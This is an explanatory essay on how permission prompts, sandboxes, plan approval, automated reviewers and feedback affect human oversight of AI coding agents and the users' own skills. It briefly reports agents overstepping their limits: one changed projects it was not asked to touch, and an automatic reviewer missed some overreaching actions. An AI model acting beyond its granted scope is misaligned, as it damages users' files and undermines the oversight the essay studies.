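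Tight limits are also inconvenient. According to Anthropic, a sandbox needs new settings for each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. An agent can also do more than the user asked while staying within its limits. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well.

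A sandbox is a good place to learn, though it doesn't preserve skill by itself. A beginner can run `find . -delete -name '*.tmp'` on a copied folder, see everything in it disappear, and work out why without losing the original files.

Plan approval lets the user make the main decision before the work starts, while she is still fresh. Suppose an agent plans to move a website by copying its database to a new server, starting the site there, redirecting visitors and deleting the old server. The user can see that the deletion should wait a month, which she might not notice if she were asked to approve it as the sixtieth command of the afternoon. But approving a vague step such as "remove unused files" leaves the agent to decide which files are unused.

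Plan approval probably works best when the agent also stops before any step the user can't undo. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. This preference doesn't show that they caught more mistakes. Reading plans gives the user practice in deciding what to do and in what order, but not in reading commands.

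### What a prompt could tell the user

An agent might describe the command `rsync -a --delete site/ backup/` as "Back up the site". The command copies the site's files into the backup folder, but it also deletes every file in the backup that the site no longer has. If someone had accidentally deleted files from the site, it could destroy the only remaining copies.

Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether the user can reverse an action and how, and add a stronger warning or a second confirmation if she can't. For this command, the prompt could read "Copies 14 files. Permanently deletes 212 files from the backup." The figures can come from `rsync`'s `--dry-run` option, which reports what the command would do without doing it, instead of from the agent's description. A script such as `setup.py` usually has no similar option, so the prompt would have to state that the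 script's effects are unknown.

Salerno and colleagues based this idea on interviews and a survey and didn't test it. Clear wording isn't always enough, since people in Yan's experiment approved overreach. A warning of permanent loss would also lose its effect if it appeared on every prompt, so tools would have to reserve it for the few commands that warrant it.

Refusals could also be more informative. A user who won't let an agent read her password file may object to its reading that one file or to any action that needs her password. Salerno and colleagues want tools to let her specify which.

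They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. Some researchers are building systems that use a developer's past decisions to learn when an agent should ask for approval. If a tired developer approves 30 deletions without reading them, a system that learns only from her approvals would ask her about fewer deletions in the future. Her refusals and the approvals she took time over would be better evidence of what she wants.

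In the survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, and 56.1% wanted finer control over what it could do. A record can help the user repair the damage from a bad command and find out what went wrong, but it can't stop the command from running.

Prompts that show a command's effects could still weaken the user's skill. A reviewer most needs to be able to predict what a command will do, and she doesn't have to predict it when the prompt already shows that the command will make 212 deletions.

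### Automated review

In Anthropic's own tests, its automatic reviewer missed 17% of 52 overreaching actions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

If 10 in every 10,000 commands are harmful, the reviewer would stop about 8 of them at these rates, along with about 40 harmless commands (9,990 × 0.004). Five in six blocks would be mistakes, but 48 blocks are much less trouble than 10,000 prompts, and a mistaken block usually does little harm.

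Anthropic says the reviewer is a substantial improvement for someone who had turned all checks off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every action carefully. The careful reader also loses daily practice when the reviewer takes over, while a user who never read the approval prompts loses none. The careful reader could keep manual approval for work on a live server and leave the rest to the reviewer.

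### An experiment with feedback

There is much less evidence about how to preserve skill. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested two ideas on 704 adults in the UK. Participants practised on ten fraction problems, then solved six new ones without help. One group practised without AI, while the other four groups had an assistant that gave guidance by default and a complete answer only on request.

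Two of these groups received metacognitive feedback, which helps people judge their own thinking. After each problem, they read a short note on how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice, and what to watch for next. The note didn't tell them how much help to ask for. Two groups, including one that also got the feedback, earned 10 points for a correct answer with guidance or no help, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer. The points had no cash value.

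| Group | People | Practice problems where they asked for the answer | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Overall, people who received feedback asked for the answer on about 11.5% of the problems, compared with 16.5% for the other AI users. They also scored higher on the six-question test, at about 66% compared with 60%, a difference of about a third of a question. Points had no reliable effect on either result.

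The evidence for the feedback is encouraging but thin. Maier and colleagues had said in advance that they would test only for an improvement, and both effects were statistically significant on that test (p = 0.026 and p = 0.030). A two-sided test, which also allows for a decline, would double those values to 0.052 and 0.060, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants were also tested right after practice, so it is not known whether the gain would last a week.

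People who had AI without feedback or points scored only slightly lower than people without AI, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Those who had AI with feedback did about as well as people without AI. The feedback may therefore keep AI users from falling behind, but it didn't put them ahead.

Feedback made little difference to whether people ever asked for an answer. About 38% of the group with feedback alone did so at least once, much the same as with AI only. But people who had just asked for an answer were less likely to ask again on the next problem if they were getting feedback (56%, compared with 70% without it). The feedback notes seem to have interrupted a habit, perhaps more by reminding people that they had come to practise than by giving them insight, since the notes didn't make them detectably better at judging their own ability.

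Approving commands can become a habit too. A tool might display the message, "You approved the last 30 commands within two seconds each. Four of them deleted files." The experiment is some evidence that such a message could change what a user does next. But the participants had signed up to practise fractions, whereas a user with a broken website wants it fixed and may ignore the message.

### Agents that teach, and agents that slow people down

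Mehra and colleagues propose a more ambitious design: a second set of agents watches the coding agent and teaches the developer about its work. Their prototype, SHIELD, runs inside VS Code alongside Claude Code. In their example, a developer asks the coding agent to fix a payment system that retries failed messages at fixed intervals. The agent replaces the fixed intervals with random delays that grow after each failure. SHIELD then prompts the developer, in a side panel, to explain the idea behind the change. If the answer shows a gap, SHIELD offers a short lesson and later checks whether the developer has understood.

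Mehra and colleagues argue that such lessons should concern the work at hand, appear only when the developer is likely to learn something, and never interrupt. SHIELD keeps a map of what each developer seems to know, so that an expert doesn't get lessons on the basics.

The SHIELD team has shown the prototype to people inside their company, Accenture, and reports promising reactions, but still plans to study its effects on learning and productivity. One weakness is that SHIELD can start its map from the developer's past code and treat whatever appears there as current knowledge. An administrator who wrote `find` commands two years ago and has since forgotten them would count as knowing them. SHIELD also bases its lessons on the coding agent's account of its reasoning, so if the agent has misunderstood the problem, the developer may learn the misunderstanding.

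SHIELD also doesn't prevent harm, because it shows its lesson in a panel that the user reads only after the change. Friction, a deliberate obstacle that makes the user stop and think, can come before the change. Dias Duran argues for it in *Friction, Flow, and the Potential Deskilling Effect of Vibe Coding*. "Vibe coding" means accepting AI-written code without studying it. She suggests that before a session, developers could decide which tasks to keep for themselves, such as anything that stores customers' data. During the session, the tool could pause at critical parts or offer several options. Afterwards, the agent could write a summary for the developer to learn from.

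Dias Duran doesn't test any of these, and she accepts that some friction only gets in people's way. Permission prompts already add friction, and users respond by turning them off. A pause is more likely to work if it's rare and users can't get past it by reflex, for instance if they must type the name of a database before the agent deletes it. Typing the name would mainly prevent harm. Users would learn more if they had to choose between two ways of fixing a fault, provided they understood the difference.

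Maier and colleagues think friction may explain why AI did so little harm in their experiment. Participants had to ask explicitly for a complete answer, and fewer than 40% of the group that had only AI ever did. Liu and colleagues did find harm, and 61% of their participants said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. The two studies differ in other ways, so the friction explanation is only a guess.

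Refusing to give any answers is riskier. According to research that Maier and colleagues cite, it can discourage weaker learners and make them depend on the assistant more, and some people turn to an unrestricted assistant instead. A tool for learners can give a hint first and still give the answer to anyone who asks.

### Practice by hand, and guessing first

Users can also protect their skills without new tools. In *Agentic Skill Decay*, Osmani (2026) advises new programmers to form a hypothesis before they ask an agent for anything, predict what might fail, and sometimes work through a problem by hand. He writes that he learned mostly from small failures, and that finishing a task doesn't mean anyone has learned from it. His advice comes from experience, and he offers no test of it.

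The administrator in the invented example wrote a fifth of her commands herself, and her skill levelled off at 20 points if she approved the others unread or at 60 if she read them closely. If she also wrote every command herself one day a week, these levels would rise to 36 and 68. In this model the practice day helps, but close reading on the other four days helps more. The result depends on the assumption that reading gives half as much practice as writing, which nobody has measured for commands.

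Practising on a live server could do harm, especially if the user is rusty. She would do better to practise by restoring last night's backup by hand on a spare machine, which would also test the backup. The faults she practises on should vary, since the 747 pilots who had rehearsed puzzling instrument readings did no better when something really surprised them. A colleague could break a copy of the server in some new way and leave her to find the fault.

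Guessing what a command will do before reading the explanation takes less time. Suppose the user sees the `rsync` command, covers the description and predicts that it will copy the site into the backup. Then she reads that it will also delete 212 files. She has learned what `--delete` does and caught the danger before approving the command. If she can't make any prediction, she has good reason not to approve it yet.

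Some research on learning supports having the user predict what a command will do before she sees its effects. Maier and colleagues cite studies in which people who produced an answer themselves remembered more than those who read one, but no study described here has tested this with commands. Predicting would be impractical for 200 prompts a day, but three predictions a day at 30 seconds each add up to only about six hours over a working year. The user should choose commands that write or delete something, because she will learn little from predicting a folder listing. A tool could help by hiding the list of effects until she has made her guess, provided that it always shows the list before she can approve.

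### What developers ask of their models

The agent's behaviour also matters, because the agent decides when to explain, when to ask and when to proceed. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) in training its general-purpose models. It describes the values and behaviour that the company wants from them.

Anthropic wants Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". It doesn't want Claude to hedge everything or refuse whenever there is doubt. But it also says that helpfulness should reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions", and not just follow instructions or please the user. These aims can conflict. For example, a student who asks for a finished script may also want to be able to write one by the summer.

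Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules, but supports rules when errors would be severe enough that predictable behaviour matters most. By that reasoning, a model should use judgement about how much to explain, but follow a firm rule for deletions that nobody can undo. Anthropic also worries about what a model learns from having to follow a rule when it doesn't help. In its example, a model that always recommends professional help might learn to care more about protecting itself from blame than about the person. A model that had to explain every command, even to users who didn't want explanations, might learn the same thing.

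OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI says that a model can reduce the impact of its errors by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty, staying within bounds and giving users what they need to make informed decisions (OpenAI, 2025). An agent that followed this advice would mention the deletions when describing the `rsync` command, instead of writing only "Back up the site".

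OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* includes an example in which a developer has told the model to act as a mathematics tutor and give a ninth-grade student hints instead of the solution. If the student's instructions conflict with the developer's, the developer's take precedence. A school can therefore set up a tutor that gives only hints, even when a student would rather have the answer.

These documents describe how Anthropic intends Claude to behave, and Anthropic warns that Claude might not always behave that way. Anthropic also says that Claude is central to its commercial success, and a company can earn more from a user who can't manage without its agent. The agent's behaviour in real sessions is therefore better evidence than its developer's documents of whether it keeps users competent and in charge.

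### One request from three people

Suppose a user tells an agent, "My disk is full. Can you free up some space?" The agent finds 40 gigabytes of downloaded packages, which the system can fetch again, and a 60-gigabyte folder of finished videos. It can't find another copy of the videos.

The first user has said that she wants to learn to look after her own machine. The agent can show her the list of folders and ask which she would clear first. If she picks the videos because they take up the most room, it can explain that the packages are replaceable and the videos may not be. Then she can type the command herself to remove the packages. The agent should take over if she gets tired of this and asks it to.

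The second is an expert whose website is down because the disk is full, and she has told the agent to hurry. The agent should clear the packages at once and report in one line what it removed, since she doesn't need a lesson. It also shouldn't propose deleting the videos, because clearing the packages is enough to get the site running and she is more likely to agree to something careless in an emergency.

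The third is a novice who approves everything. If the agent asks whether it may delete the videos, she will say yes, and the agent will learn very little about what she wants. It should remove the packages, tell her in plain words what it did, and leave the videos alone. If she needs more space later, it can help her copy the videos to an external disk and check that the copies play before it deletes anything. That takes longer, but it doesn't depend on her noticing the danger.

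In all three cases, the agent deletes the packages and keeps the videos. How much it should explain depends on whether the user wants to learn, but a permanent deletion is no safer when the user is inexperienced or in a hurry.

Questions are useful when the answer could change what the agent does. Wang and colleagues cite research in which letting agents ask for clarification raised their task success by up to 74%. But each question takes some of the user's attention. If an agent asks separately for permission to remove the packages, empty a temporary folder and check the result, the user will be paying less attention when it asks about the videos.

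The agent also has to judge which kind of user it has, and it can easily be wrong. A simple question or a spelling mistake doesn't show that someone is a novice. Osmani thinks most people don't ask agents to teach them, partly because they don't know they can. An agent could ask once, at the start of a project, "Do you want to learn how this works, or just have it done?" and let the user change the answer at any time.

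### Who decides what help is good for her?

A model that gives lessons to people who only wanted a full disk cleared could be accused of paternalism, overriding someone's choice for her own good. Some safeguards aren't paternalistic. An agent that insists on checking before it deletes a colleague's branches is protecting the colleague. If it asks before deleting the user's only copy of her videos, it learns what she wants and lets her decide.

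The charge of paternalism is much stronger when a tool withholds help to keep someone in practice. An adult may not want to remember what `--delete` does, and may prefer to spend the time on her children or on running a bakery. An AI company is badly placed to tell her she is wrong, because it doesn't know what else she has to do and can't know which skills will still be useful in five years. Compulsory lessons would also be hardest on people with the least time.

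The best reply is that people sometimes want help that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. The student in Balepur and colleagues' experiment who rarely reviewed the agent's changes knew that this was bad for her. She was in much the same position as someone who buys cigarettes a week after deciding to quit. Giving her the quickest help would satisfy her immediate wish but go against another wish she also had.

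This reply is true of some people, but it's easy to abuse. A company could defend almost any nuisance by claiming that users would be grateful for it if they thought it through. Many users would think it through and still choose to depend on the agent. The baker, for example, could understand what she was giving up and decide that her time is better spent on cakes.

It's safer to rely on what a user has decided than to guess what she would decide. The agent can ask her when she isn't trying to finish something. If a student says in September that she wants to write her own scripts, the agent has a reason in November to offer a hint before the answer. It still shouldn't refuse her the answer, because she may have a good reason for wanting it that day. A school is in a different position because it has agreed to teach her and will test her on the result.

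The kind of feedback Maier and colleagues tested is easier to defend than withholding answers, because it gives users accurate information about what they have been doing and leaves all the help available. Users could still come to find it annoying. Maier and colleagues measured how hard people found the work, but not whether they welcomed the feedback, so users should at least be able to turn it off.

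When work is quiet, an experienced administrator might tell her agent to make her predict three commands a day, and to skip the exercise whenever the site is down. The agent would then be holding her to her own plan. If she turns the exercise off a month later, having seen what she forgets and decided she doesn't mind, the agent should leave it off.
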